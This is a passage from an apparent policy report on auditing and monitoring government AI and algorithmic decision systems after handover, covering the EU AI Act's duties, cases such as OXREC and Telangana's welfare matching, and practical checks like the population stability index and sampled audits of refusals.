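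University researchers can examine whatever an agency makes public. In 2020 the Dutch professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OXREC could lead to ethnic profiling. The formula uses a person's income and a score for their neighbourhood, and both may be related to ethnic background. The probation service concluded that it was not discriminating and took no measures, but the inspectorate later agreed that the two inputs posed a risk. Researchers could make this criticism from the published formula, but they could not have found the swapped formulas that way, because that fault existed only in the service's own software. To find it, they would have needed the code, or a set of real cases with both the answers staff entered and the resulting scores.

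Journalists and campaigners usually have less access than that, but they can find the people affected. Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana, combines more than 30 government databases to check who is eligible for welfare. Kapur and Santhosh report in IDR, an Indian publication on social development, that the state removed about 100,000 ration cards when it tried the system in Hyderabad in 2016. Some 19,000 people applied again, and officials restored about 14,000 of the cards after checking. The government presented the other 86,000 as a saving of 46 million rupees a month.

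Nearly three-quarters of those who applied again were therefore eligible. As with Michigan's appeals, the 81,000 who did not apply may have had weaker cases. But officials had rechecked only about 5,000 of the 86,000 removals, so no one can say that all 86,000 were correct.

A joint investigation published in 2024 documented cases in which faulty record matching may have led the state of Telangana to treat eligible families as ineligible. Between 2014 and 2019, the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards without notifying each household, though the record-matching system did not cause all of these cancellations. A court made the state recheck cases. By July 2022, officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%.

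The two approval rates, 74% and 7.5%, differ too much to support a single estimate of the error rate. The exercises covered different groups, and some families' circumstances had probably changed by the time of the second. In both exercises, officials reopened individual cases, which no outsider could have done. The figures on restored cards did not depend on access to the program's code, so they provide little evidence of which part of the matching failed. A technical reconstruction would need the matching rules and the original records, which contain personal details that a government has good reason to protect.

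Outside investigators and official auditors can make up for some of each other's limits. Journalists can find ten families who lost their food cards because of a mismatch in their records, and an auditor with access to the database can count how many others have the same mismatch. OECD's *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions* describes the media, academics and civil society groups as contributing evidence to public audits. In *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, Wieringa (2023) studied the court case over SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and concluded that political scrutiny before a system starts is vital but precarious.

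### What a yearly audit finds and what it misses

A yearly audit is well suited to faults that stay in place until someone looks for them, because an auditor can catch them equally easily at any time of year. Examples include a departed engineer's account that is still open, an income limit still at its launch value, swapped formulas, missing contracts and a lack of accuracy checks.

A fault that begins between audits can do harm for months before anyone finds it. The benefit office's mistake about seasonal wages causes 16 wrongful refusals a month. If it begins just after an annual audit, 192 families will have lost the allowance by the next one. The audit itself also takes time. The Dutch inspectors began their study of the probation service in January 2025, gave managers their first findings in July and published in February 2026. If the benefit office also had to wait six months for the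 first findings, 288 families would have lost the allowance by then.

An auditor may also check the system and still miss the fault. This could happen, for example, if the auditor visits 30 households, chosen at random from everyone the office refused in the past year, to check their real incomes.

| When the fault began | Refusals in the year | Wrongful refusals among them | Chance that all 30 visits miss it |
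|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months before the audit | 1,440 | 192 | About 1% |
| One month before the audit | 1,264 | 16 | About 68% |

The sample is likely to catch an old fault but miss a new one. Taking more of the 30 from recent months would help find new faults, but it would make the sample less representative of the year.

Temporary faults may leave no trace. If the employment records feed failed for three weeks in May, the auditor would find it working again in December. The wrong decisions from May would still stand, but the auditor could identify them only if the office had recorded the data the system received and what it recommended. The same applies if the provider switched models for a few days.

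About 125 of the 433 Dutch systems were neither experimental nor discontinued. If all of these were in regular use, the Court, at nine audits a year, would need almost 14 years to audit each one once. It can reasonably skip software that summarises internal documents, but it found in its inventory that agencies classify the risk of their own systems and have an incentive to classify it as low.

The office therefore needs its own checks between audits, such as reviewing a sample of decisions each month. A visiting auditor could then spend less time looking for wrong decisions and more time checking whether the office took the sample every month, whether it included refused applicants, and what it did about the errors it found.

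## Who has the duty and the power to correct or stop the system after handover?

If an auditor finds that the benefit office has been wrongly refusing seasonal workers, it can recommend a correction to the system. Whether anyone makes the correction depends on who has a legal duty to act, and on who has the accounts, records and money. After a handover, the duty and the resources may belong to different organisations. The European Union's AI Act divides the legal duties in unusual detail, so we will assume for now that the office is in an EU country.

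### What EU law requires of providers and agencies

The Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 72*, the provider must collect and analyse data on such a system's performance throughout its lifetime and have a written plan for doing so. The provider needs the agency's help because it never meets the applicants. Automated monitoring would also miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

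The provider must also report serious incidents to a national authority. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* allows up to 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two in certain cases such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. The authority has seven days to respond and can order a recall, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

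A wrongful refusal may not count as a serious incident. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The fruit picker's case would probably have to qualify as a breach of those laws, and the provider could argue that misreading a seasonal wage is an ordinary mistake. Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition leaves out near misses, so nobody has to report the cases that a caseworker caught in time. They also ask whether a recurring fault is one incident or many, which matters here because each refusal looks minor by itself.

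The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets out the agency's own duties, which include assigning oversight of the system to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The table lists the agency's other main duties alongside the provider's.

| Situation | Provider | Operating agency |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Collects and analyses performance data | Monitors the system according to its instructions, and keeps the automatic logs it controls for at least six months |
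| Someone has reason to think the system presents a risk | Investigates the cause and informs the authority | Suspends use, and informs the provider and the authority |
| A serious incident | Reports it, investigates and corrects the fault | Informs the provider at once, then the authority |
| The agency cannot reach the provider | | Takes over the provider's duties under Article 73, with the necessary changes |

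The last row could cause trouble after a handover because Article 73 covers investigation and correction as well as reporting. If the provider has closed down, a plain reading of the law would leave the benefit office responsible for correcting a system it may be unable to change.

The provider may even be the organisation that has just left. The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, includes any body that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. If the charity had commissioned the benefit system and supplied it under its own name, it would probably be the provider. Its duties would then continue after its grant and its engineers' contracts had ended. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often much more complex than the Act's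 fixed roles.

### When an agency becomes the provider

An agency can take on a provider's duties without meaning to. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, this happens if the agency puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A benefit office that started using a general-purpose chatbot to assess applications would probably meet the last condition.

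The rule on modifications affects repairs. Broadly, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system complies with the Act. Raising the income limit each year would probably not count, since the designers expected someone to do it. Having a local programmer retrain the model on seasonal wages might count, and the office would then take on all of a provider's duties, including monitoring the system for its lifetime. A cautious manager could reasonably prefer to leave the model alone and correct the cases by hand.

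An agency in this position is entitled to help from the original provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also made refusal to cooperate punishable by fines. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Only agencies that have become providers have this right, so an office that only wants its existing system repaired cannot rely on it.

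Such an office would have to rely on Article 20, which requires a provider to correct a system if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act. The provider might reply that the system is as accurate as stated in its documentation, and that mistakes about a few fruit pickers fall within the stated error rate. The office would have a much stronger claim if a contract required the provider to correct specific faults.

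### When the EU's rules start

The 2026 amendments postponed many of these duties.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, formally including Articles 72 and 73 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for high-risk uses such as benefits, including Articles 25 and 26 |
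| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay does not cover Articles 72 and 73 because they are in a different chapter. It is unclear how much force they have in the meantime, since the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet.

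If the charity put the benefit system into service in November 2026 and nobody significantly changed its design, the provider and the office would have until August 2030 to comply. Engineers on a two-year contract would have left 21 months before the deadline. The European Union's amendments also extend the exemption to later copies of the same model, so the charity could install the unchanged system in a second district in 2029, and that office would have the same deadline.

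### What applies outside the EU

The EU's AI Act does little for a clinic in Kigali. It applies to agencies based in the EU, to systems placed on the market or put into service there, and to systems elsewhere whose output is used there. It does not cover a tool that an American company supplies to Rwandan clinics for Rwandan patients, and it generally would not cover a French company's tool supplied only abroad. Even if the French company also sold the tool in France, Article 73 would not require it to report an incident in Kigali, because the article requires reports to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred.

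Some governments have rules for their own agencies. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has an AI technical standard that covers both vendors' systems and those agencies build themselves, according to GovTech Review's *DTA releases new AI technical standard*. DTA's *Statement 38* requires agencies to keep testing a system after launch, measure drift, and make sure operators know when, why and how to intervene. It also instructs them to look for missing data, such as signs that certain groups are not using the system. That check could reveal that fruit pickers had stopped applying. DTA's *Statement 39* adds a process for grading incidents, finding their causes and correcting them.

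The standard's criteria use the word "must", but when DTA (2025) announced the standard, it only "encouraged" agencies to begin applying it. The US government has gone further on when to stop a system. OMB, the White House budget office, told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to have a plan for discontinuing any "high-impact" AI that performs poorly, and to stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risk. People harmed by such a system should also get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. An agency can obtain a waiver from the minimum practices, but it must publish the waiver with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would not have covered Michigan's state unemployment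 agency.

Kenya, where Penda works, and Rwanda, where Horizon1000 is starting, do not appear to have a law in force like the EU's AI Act. Their data protection laws come closest. Section 35 of Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person in writing, and the person can then ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. Rwanda's 2021 data protection law gives a similar right. Both laws allow exceptions, such as when another law authorises the automated decision.

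These rights would suit automatic decisions such as MiDAS's fraud findings. They fit AI Consult and the benefit system poorly, because a clinician or caseworker makes the final decision, at least formally. The fruit picker could argue that a caseworker who accepts every recommendation unread is not really deciding, but they would first have to find out that this was happening. Both laws also let people correct wrong personal data, but as in Jordan, that does not help when the data are right and the problem is the formula.

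Another provision of Rwanda's law, which may matter more after a handover, requires organisations to store personal data inside the country unless the supervisory authority authorises them to store it abroad. A health ministry could use this rule to find out where a tool's records are and who controls them, but the rule would not oblige the tool's provider to monitor or repair it.

### One correction from start to finish

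Suppose the benefit office discovers the mistake about seasonal wages nine months after it began. Each month the office wrongly refused 16 families, two of whom have won appeals. The other 14 a month, 126 families in all, have received nothing.

| Step | What the office needs | What happens if that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the error | A manager with authority, and an administrator account | Staff can disregard the recommendations, but they cannot switch off any refusals that the system sends automatically. |
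| Find everyone affected | Records of the data the system received, its recommendation and the final decision | Staff have to reread every refusal. |
| Recalculate | The rules and settings from the time of each decision, and either staff time or a corrected program | Staff cannot tell which refusals were wrong, or have to wait for the provider. |
| Notify the families | Current addresses or phone numbers | Letters go to people who have moved. |
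| Repay them | Money, and permission to spend it on past months | The families get an apology and no payment. |

Whoever stops the error should save a copy of the settings first. Otherwise the office may never be able to show which rule caused the refusals or when it took effect. After a serious incident, EU law similarly requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later study of the causes.

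The EU's six-month minimum for logs would be too short for this correction. If the office deleted its logs after six months, it would have none for the first three months of the error, when it refused 42 of the 126 families. It could still look for those families in the application files, but it would have to reread about 360 refusals. The minimum also covers only logs that the agency controls. If the logs are on the charity's server, the office might have none at all.

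Recalculating old cases can be easier than correcting the software. Suppose a fruit picker earns 240 units a month for three months and nothing for the rest of the year. The system counts 240 a month, which is above the limit of 100. If the office's rules count yearly income, the right figure is 720 ÷ 12 = 60 a month, and the family qualifies. A caseworker can do this on paper, and at half an hour per case, all 126 cases would take 63 hours.

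Correcting the system for future applicants requires someone who can change the rule or retrain the model. They also need past cases to check that the change has not caused new mistakes. If the contract covers only keeping the service online, the provider can treat the correction as new work, set a price and schedule it for next year. The office may be unable to hire another firm to do it, because only the provider has the code.

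The office should do more than invite families to apply again. When officials cancelled ration cards in Hyderabad, most of the people affected did not reapply. Families may have moved, lost faith in the office or never understood why it refused them, and they could miss a message in an online account, as people did with MiDAS. A phone call or a visit would reach more of them, though not those who heard about the refusals and never applied.

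The cost of repayment grows much faster than the delay. If the allowance is due from the month of application and all the families have stayed eligible, the office owes nine payments to each family it refused in the first month, eight to each family it refused in the second, and so on:

14 × (9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 630 monthly payments

If the office had discovered the error after three months, it would have owed 14 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 84 payments. Waiting three times as long makes the bill seven and a half times as large. The missing logs also matter more than they seemed to, because the 42 families from the first three months are owed more than half of the payments (336 of 630).

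By then the donor's grant has closed, and a district office may not be allowed to use this year's budget to pay for last year's mistakes. A manager who cannot repay people has little reason to look for more who are owed money. Repayment can take more than a decade even when a national government funds it, as in Robodebt.

### Closed, hosted and open-source systems

What an agency can correct by itself depends a great deal on how it gets the software.

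| | Closed system from a vendor | Model hosted by a provider | Open-source system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The vendor, apart from any settings it opens to the agency | The provider changes the model, and the agency may be able to edit its instructions | Anyone with the skills and an administrator account |
| Can the agency return to an earlier version? | Only if the vendor kept one and agrees | Only until the provider retires it | Yes, if someone kept a copy |
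| What if the supplier closes down? | It may run until something breaks or a licence expires | It stops | It keeps running, without updates from the supplier |

These categories can overlap. The benefit system could combine a closed eligibility tool from a local firm, a hosted language model and an open-source database. If its answers suddenly changed, the office might first have to find out which supplier was responsible, and each could plausibly blame another.

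A closed system can still be a good choice if the vendor has a clear duty to repair it and enough customers to stay in business. The main danger is that the agency has nobody else to turn to, as Michigan found with MiDAS. An agency that uses a hosted model may be able to work around a fault by editing the instructions, as Penda did with its alert thresholds, but it cannot change the model itself.

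If the software is open source, the office may legally inspect the code, change it and hire any programmer to help, but the licence doesn't oblige anyone to do this work. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, published by the United Nations University, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out that an openly licensed AI system can still be out of reach because the data, computing power and expertise needed to run it are elsewhere. They recommend that such systems come with a map of who is responsible for what and a way for people to seek redress. They also treat local capacity for evaluation and audit as a prerequisite for adopting such a system.

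EU law leaves a similar gap. Article 25 requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and help they will give its provider. It exempts those who publish free and open-source tools, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The exemption is reasonable, since a volunteer who publishes code cannot promise support to every government that downloads it, but somebody else then has to provide that support.

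Local support groups do this work for DHIS2. Nobody appears to have checked the Dutch probation service's copy of OXREC, although the formula was public. For a district office without a programmer, a closed system with an enforceable repair contract may be safer than an open one that nobody maintains. Open code becomes more valuable if several agencies use the same system and can share the cost of a maintainer.

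### When the office can no longer work without the system

Stopping a faulty system is safe only if people can do its work. Before the benefit system arrived, an application took about three hours, so eight caseworkers working 150 hours a month each could just handle the 400 monthly applications. With the system, an application takes one hour, so the finance ministry does not replace the next four caseworkers who leave. If the system is then stopped, the remaining four can process only about 200 applications a month.

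The remaining four have 600 hours a month. They can handle all 400 applications with the system but only 200 by hand. If the office switched the system off because of the mistake about seasonal wages, 200 applications would join a queue every month. About 148 of these would come from eligible families, judging by the office's usual caseload. If the system stays on, it wrongly refuses 16 eligible families. A delay does less harm than a refusal if the family eventually gets its money, but after three months the queue would hold 600 applications, and the office would have no spare hours to clear it.

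The office could instead stop using the system for seasonal workers and keep it for everyone else. If 40 seasonal workers apply each month, assessing them by hand takes 120 hours and the other 360 applications take 360 hours, so four people can do all the work. This works only because the office knows whom the error affects. If a broken data feed had scrambled wages at random, the office would have no group of applications it could safely leave to the system.

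Article 26 requires an agency to suspend a system that may present a risk, and makes no exception for an agency that has lost its staff. It is unclear whether suspending the system for seasonal workers alone would be enough to comply. The Australian standard comes closer to addressing the loss of staff, since DTA tells agencies to monitor "failover mechanisms", the arrangements that take over when a system fails. In a benefit office, the main failover mechanism is a group of people who can still assess applications themselves.

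Those people can lose the ability to do so even if the office keeps their posts. A caseworker who joined after the launch may never have estimated a household's income without the software, and the old paper forms and instructions may be gone. Caseworkers could maintain the skill by handling 20 applications a month entirely by hand. That would take 40 extra hours a month, about 7% of the four caseworkers' time. It would also show how long manual work now takes, which the office needs to know before it relies on a plan to switch the system off.

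Some services never had a manual alternative. The refugee camps in Chad had no radiologists, so nobody can take over if the tool that reads tuberculosis images develops a fault. The clinic could send more patients for laboratory tests, if it has them. Otherwise it has to choose between a tool that misses some cases and no screening, and to choose sensibly it needs some measure of how many cases the tool misses.

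## What can a small local team monitor, and how?

Two or three people who can use a spreadsheet could measure much of what the benefit office needs to know about its system. Suppose the office gives the job to a supervisor and two caseworkers, none of whom can program. They need a monthly file with one row per application, showing the date, the applicant's village and type of work, the wage the system received, the system's recommendation, the caseworker's decision and the system's response time.

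With that file and some time to investigate, they could run six checks. The hours are estimates for an office that receives 400 applications a month.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications and approval rates by village and type of work | An error that affects one group, or a group that has stopped applying | An error spread evenly, or a group the form does not record | 8 |
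| Override rates by caseworker | Staff who have stopped checking, or who distrust the system | Whether the overrides were right | 4 |
| Missing data | A broken or renamed data feed | Wrong values that look plausible | 4 |
| Response times | Overloaded servers, or a process stuck in a loop | Wrong answers that arrive quickly | 2 |
| Reference cases, rerun monthly | A changed model, rule or setting | Faults in live data, and kinds of applicant not in the set | 8 |
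| Audit sample of 20 refusals | Wrongful refusals from any cause | Rare errors, and families who never applied | 64 |

The checks take 90 hours in total, or 60% of one caseworker's month. The audit sample takes most of that time because someone has to find out each applicant's real circumstances. The other checks take much less time and can reveal some faults within days, but they cannot show whether the office wrongly refused a particular family.

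### Counts, overrides and missing data

The mistake about seasonal wages shows why the office should split its figures by group. It lowers the overall approval rate only from 74% to 70%, which could be chance. But the drop is among seasonal workers, who make up 40 of the 400 monthly applicants. If the office normally approves about 30 of them, it now approves 14. That number typically varies by about three by chance, so a single month's figures would justify an inquiry.

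This works only if the form records whether work is seasonal. Otherwise, the office couldn't pick out herding families and would see nothing unusual about them. Tracking more groups also produces more false alarms. If the office tracks 20 groups, and each sets off an alarm by chance one month in 20, it should expect about one false alarm a month. It could wait until the same group stands out twice in a row, but if the problem were real, wrongful refusals would continue for another month.

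The number of applications matters as well as the approval rate. If fruit pickers hear about the refusals and only those with the clearest cases still apply, their approval rate may recover while most of them go without the allowance. The team would see this in a fall from 40 applications to 15.

A fall in override rates could mean that the system has improved or that staff have stopped checking its recommendations. To find out whether staff are still checking, the supervisor could add a few made-up files with wrong recommendations to each caseworker's queue and remove them before any letters go out. If caseworkers catch nine of ten, they are still reading the files. If they catch only two, the low override rate is weak evidence that the system is accurate. Caseworkers should know that the supervisor runs these tests, but not when.

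To monitor missing data, the team should count the blanks in each field as the system received it, before any later additions. It should also look for repeated values, such as the most common wage, which a spreadsheet can find in seconds. If 150 applicants appear to earn exactly 110 units, the software is probably filling gaps with the average wage.

### The population stability index

A team with many groups to compare may want one number for how much the mix of applicants has changed. Banks use the *population stability index* (PSI) to check whether the people applying for loans still resemble those for whom they built a scoring model. The index compares each group's share of applicants now with its share in an earlier period:

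PSI = sum of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose applicants used to come equally from four areas, and the shares are now 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%.

| Area | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.0705 |
| East | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
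| South | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.0112 |
| West | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.0511 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.133 |

Both factors are positive when a share grows and negative when it shrinks, so their product is never negative. Gains in one area therefore cannot cancel losses in another.

By custom, an index below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one of 0.25 or more may mean that the model needs rebuilding. The example falls in the middle range. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis and calls them arbitrary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, instead treats anything above 0.2 as a significant change.

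The main weakness is that the thresholds do not depend on the number of cases. Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 cases spread over ten equal groups, with no change in the population, and the index still reached 0.25 about 24% of the time. With five groups, it did so about 2% of the time. A small office that splits its applicants into too many groups could keep investigating changes that are due only to chance.

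Whether the benefit office's 0.133 is strong or weak evidence of a real change depends on the number of applications. With 400 applications in four groups, chance alone would push the index above 0.02 in about one month in 20, so 0.133 almost certainly reflects a real change. With 50 applications, chance alone would produce 0.133 or more in nearly one month in ten.

The index also works badly when people from one area stop applying altogether, which is one of the most important changes. The formula then requires the logarithm of zero, and the result is infinite (*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023). Potgieter and colleagues give a version that avoids this by leaving out empty groups. But if one of four equal areas disappears and the others rise to a third each, that version gives only 0.07, which is below the customary thresholds for action.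 Someone should therefore always look at the shares themselves.

A simpler approach is to set a limit on how much any group's share can change, such as five percentage points. Potgieter and colleagues base their alternative statistic on such a tolerance, with limits that depend on the number of cases. In the example, the northern area's share has grown by 15 points. With 400 applications, chance typically moves a 25% share by about two points, so a five-point limit is reasonable. With only 50, chance moves it by about six points, so the same limit would cause frequent false alarms.

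The office may learn more by applying the index to wages than to areas. Suppose it divides past applicants into four wage bands, with 25% of them in each. A broken feed then fills most records with the average wage, which puts 85% of applicants in one band and 5% in each of the others. The index rises to 1.70. But the mistake about seasonal wages could leave every share unchanged, because the applicants and the wages the system receives are the same as before. The index would then be zero whether or not the system treats those applicants correctly.

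### How PROMPTS found a fault that outage monitors missed

PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, has used simple measures of this kind to find a fault. It is run by Jacaranda Health, a non-profit based in Nairobi. The service sends health advice and appointment reminders, and mothers can text back with questions. According to MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, a language model answers the common questions and passes riskier ones to nurses. By 20 November 2026 the service had reached 4.4 million mothers in Kenya, Ghana, Tanzania and Nigeria.

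Jacaranda follows the service with what it calls the PROMPTS Health Score. Williams (2026), in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*, lists its five parts:

- the time a mother takes to complete enrolment
- the share of mothers who consent
- the share of outgoing messages that arrive
- the share of incoming questions that the helpdesk resolves
- the time data take to pass between the messaging system, the model and the helpdesk

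None of these requires knowledge of machine learning.

In Ghana, response times rose from under two seconds to a peak of 45 seconds over one month. Conventional outage monitors showed nothing wrong because every server was still online, but the servers were receiving 1.5 to 2 times as much work as they could handle. Jacaranda found that about 5% of the 27,000 Ghanaian mothers on the service, or roughly 1,350, had no pregnancy status in their records. The software could not process those records and retried them endlessly, which slowed replies for everyone. A targeted fix brought the load back to normal.

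The people who found and fixed the fault worked for Jacaranda, which runs the service and had not handed it over. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, describes a standing team that includes managers, nurses and clinical officers and actively monitors PROMPTS. Jacaranda also has staff in Ghana. Future of Good's *From training rooms to text messages* quotes the programme's coordinator at an office in Accra. Williams credits the repair to Jacaranda but does not say whether the engineers worked in Accra or Nairobi. Either way, they could see the load on the servers, read the records and change the software.

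After a handover, a local team could probably have done part of this. Staff could have found a 45-second delay by timing replies with a stopwatch, and a monthly count of blanks would have revealed the missing pregnancy statuses. They might also have stopped the retries without changing the code, by phoning the mothers and filling in the missing data. At five minutes each, 1,350 calls would take about 113 hours. But someone would first have had to suspect that blank fields were causing the slow replies, which is hard to see without access to the servers.

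Slow replies can also change how people use a service. In 2024 Jacaranda noticed that a small group of mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. The conversation logs showed mothers resending the same question because they had received no reply. A manager who looked only at message counts might have mistaken this for enthusiasm. The questions were waiting for the human helpdesk because the model had not been confident enough to answer them. Jacaranda retrained the model on more topics, and response times came down.

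These examples come from Jacaranda's own account, and an organisation is more likely to publicise the faults it found than those it missed. The Health Score also measures whether messages move through the service, not whether the advice is right. PROMPTS asks mothers whether each reply answered their question, but a mother may be satisfied with bad advice, much as Penda's clinicians gave positive ratings to almost every answer they rated.

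In July 2026 the Ghana Health Service and Jacaranda launched the service in Ghana as Nurse Mary, together with a regional helpdesk at a hospital in Accra (Aryeetey, 2026, *GHS, Jacaranda deploy AI tool for maternal care*). The helpdesk lets Ghanaian staff see mothers' questions directly, and would be a natural place for them to learn to monitor the service.

### Reference cases

A reference case is an application whose right answer the office already knows. The team enters the same set of cases every month and compares the system's answers with the right ones and with last month's. For the benefit office, 40 made-up applicants might be enough to start. They should include a fruit picker who earns 240 units a month for three months, a household just below the income limit and another just above it, and a family whose wage record is missing. Pairs that differ only in the applicant's name or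 village can reveal favouritism, as Facchini's tests of start-up founders did.

The set could have exposed the mistake about seasonal wages before launch if someone had thought to include a seasonal worker. Reruns are most useful for finding changes that nobody announced, such as a new model behind the same name or an edited threshold. If the system uses a fixed formula, any changed answer needs an explanation.

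A language model may change some answers by chance. The team can measure how often this happens by running the set several times in the first week. If 5% of answers normally differ between runs, the team should expect about two changes a month among 40 cases. Chance alone would produce six or more in only about one month in 70, so six changes would be a sensible threshold for an alarm. A change in the answer for a widow with no income deserves attention even if it is the only one.

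The right answers can also go out of date, for example if they are still based on the income limit from the launch year. The team should recalculate them each year from the current rules and a price index, without looking at the system's settings. If the system then refused a household that now qualifies, the team would know that nobody had raised the limit.

Reference cases can miss problems with live data. The team types them in by hand, so they may bypass the ministry's employment records. If a renamed column breaks the feed from those records, all 40 cases could still come out right while real applicants get wrong recommendations. The count of missing data catches this kind of failure.

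Building a good test set for a health tool takes more work because experts have to agree on the right answers. Endless Health and The Agency Fund have given ten organisations, including Jacaranda and Penda, $20,000 each to build tests from real health-service data over 120 days. The organisations will publish their tests under open licences, so a small clinic may eventually be able to use their cases instead of writing its own. The funders acknowledge that this work covers only model performance. It does not test whether staff use the tools well.

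### Auditing a random sample of refusals

Of the six checks, only an audit sample can find a wrongful refusal that nobody has thought to look for. U.S. states have drawn random samples of refused unemployment claims every week since August 2001, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Each state reviews 150 refusals a year for each of three types of reason, such as insufficient past wages. Trained investigators reconstruct each decision from verified information.

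*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of refusals over the previous ten years were improper, which suggests that wrongful refusals are common even in a mature system. Most of those decisions had nothing to do with AI, but the figures are a good reason for an office to measure its own error rate before setting an alarm.

The audits can also identify the cause of improper refusals. In the US state of Georgia, nearly 35% of refusals for insufficient wages were improper in 2023, compared with about 11% nationally. Wrong wage figures accounted for 98% of the errors investigators found in these Georgia refusals. An office with that result would know to check its wage records first.

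Before monitoring starts, the benefit office has to decide what counts as an error. In California, investigators found some error in 97% of refusals for insufficient wages, but only about 26% of those refusals were improper. Most of the other errors were procedural, and the applicant did not qualify anyway. Similarly, New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* describes food aid reviews in which an unclear notice makes a case an error even if the refusal was correct. The office should record both improper refusals and procedural errors but count them separately. Otherwise, a badly worded letter could set off an alarm meant for cases in which families lost money.

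The team should also sample refusals separately from approvals, as US rules require for food aid. A random sample of 20 from all 400 applications would include only about five refusals.

### How many errors should raise an alarm?

Suppose a regional agency that covers several districts checks 200 random refusals every month. Normally 5% of refusals are wrong, so it expects about 10 errors, and it raises an alarm if it finds 17 or more. The number of errors in such a sample follows the binomial distribution. If a share *p* of all refusals is wrong, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors is:

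C(200, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*)

C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 200. Adding up the chances for every *k* from 17 to 200 gives the chance of an alarm, which is 2.4% when 5% of refusals are wrong and 79.3% when 10% are wrong. At a 5% error rate, the agency would therefore have about one false alarm every three and a half years. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the alarm would go off in about four months out of five.

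The choice of 17 is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults.

| Errors that raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a month (5% wrong) | Chance of catching the rise in a month (10% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or more | 13% | 94% |
| 17 or more | 2.4% | 79% |
| 20 or more | 0.3% | 53% |

An agency that can investigate quickly might prefer to set the alarm at 14, which would catch almost every rise but give about three false alarms every two years. These figures depend heavily on the share of refusals that are normally wrong. If it were 12%, which is within the US range, an alarm at 17 would sound nearly every month. The agency should therefore spend the first few months measuring that share before it sets the alarm.

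Staff time is a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Information Collection* (2026) estimates that US states spend 121,597 hours a year on the forms and records for 38,303 reviews of refused or ended food aid, or about 3.2 hours per case. At that rate, reviewing 200 cases a month would take roughly 635 hours, the work of more than four full-time people. Home visits would add to this. The Federal Register (2026) puts the average for each of 53 state agencies at about 723 cases a year, or 60 a month, so even US states review far fewer than 200 a month.

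A quick check of the file might take half an hour per case, which would reduce the time for 200 cases to 100 hours. It would find misapplied rules but not wrong facts in the file. For example, a caseworker who rereads the fruit picker's file and sees a wage of 240 units might well agree with the refusal.

Clear questions can make a review faster and more consistent. Two people may disagree about whether a refusal was "reasonable", but they will usually agree about whether the wage matches the employer's record or whether the applicant works all year. When Google Research tested ways to rate AI answers about health, reviewers agreed more often when they used yes/no questions than when they used rating scales. A version that asked only the relevant questions cut the review time by more than half. Reviewing a benefit file is a different task, so the time saved may differ.

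### What a district office can manage

The made-up benefit office issues only about 104 refusals a month, so it cannot audit 200. It could check 20 a month, or five a week, in about 64 hours. Weekly sampling spreads the work and gives the office some chance of catching a fault that lasts only a few weeks.

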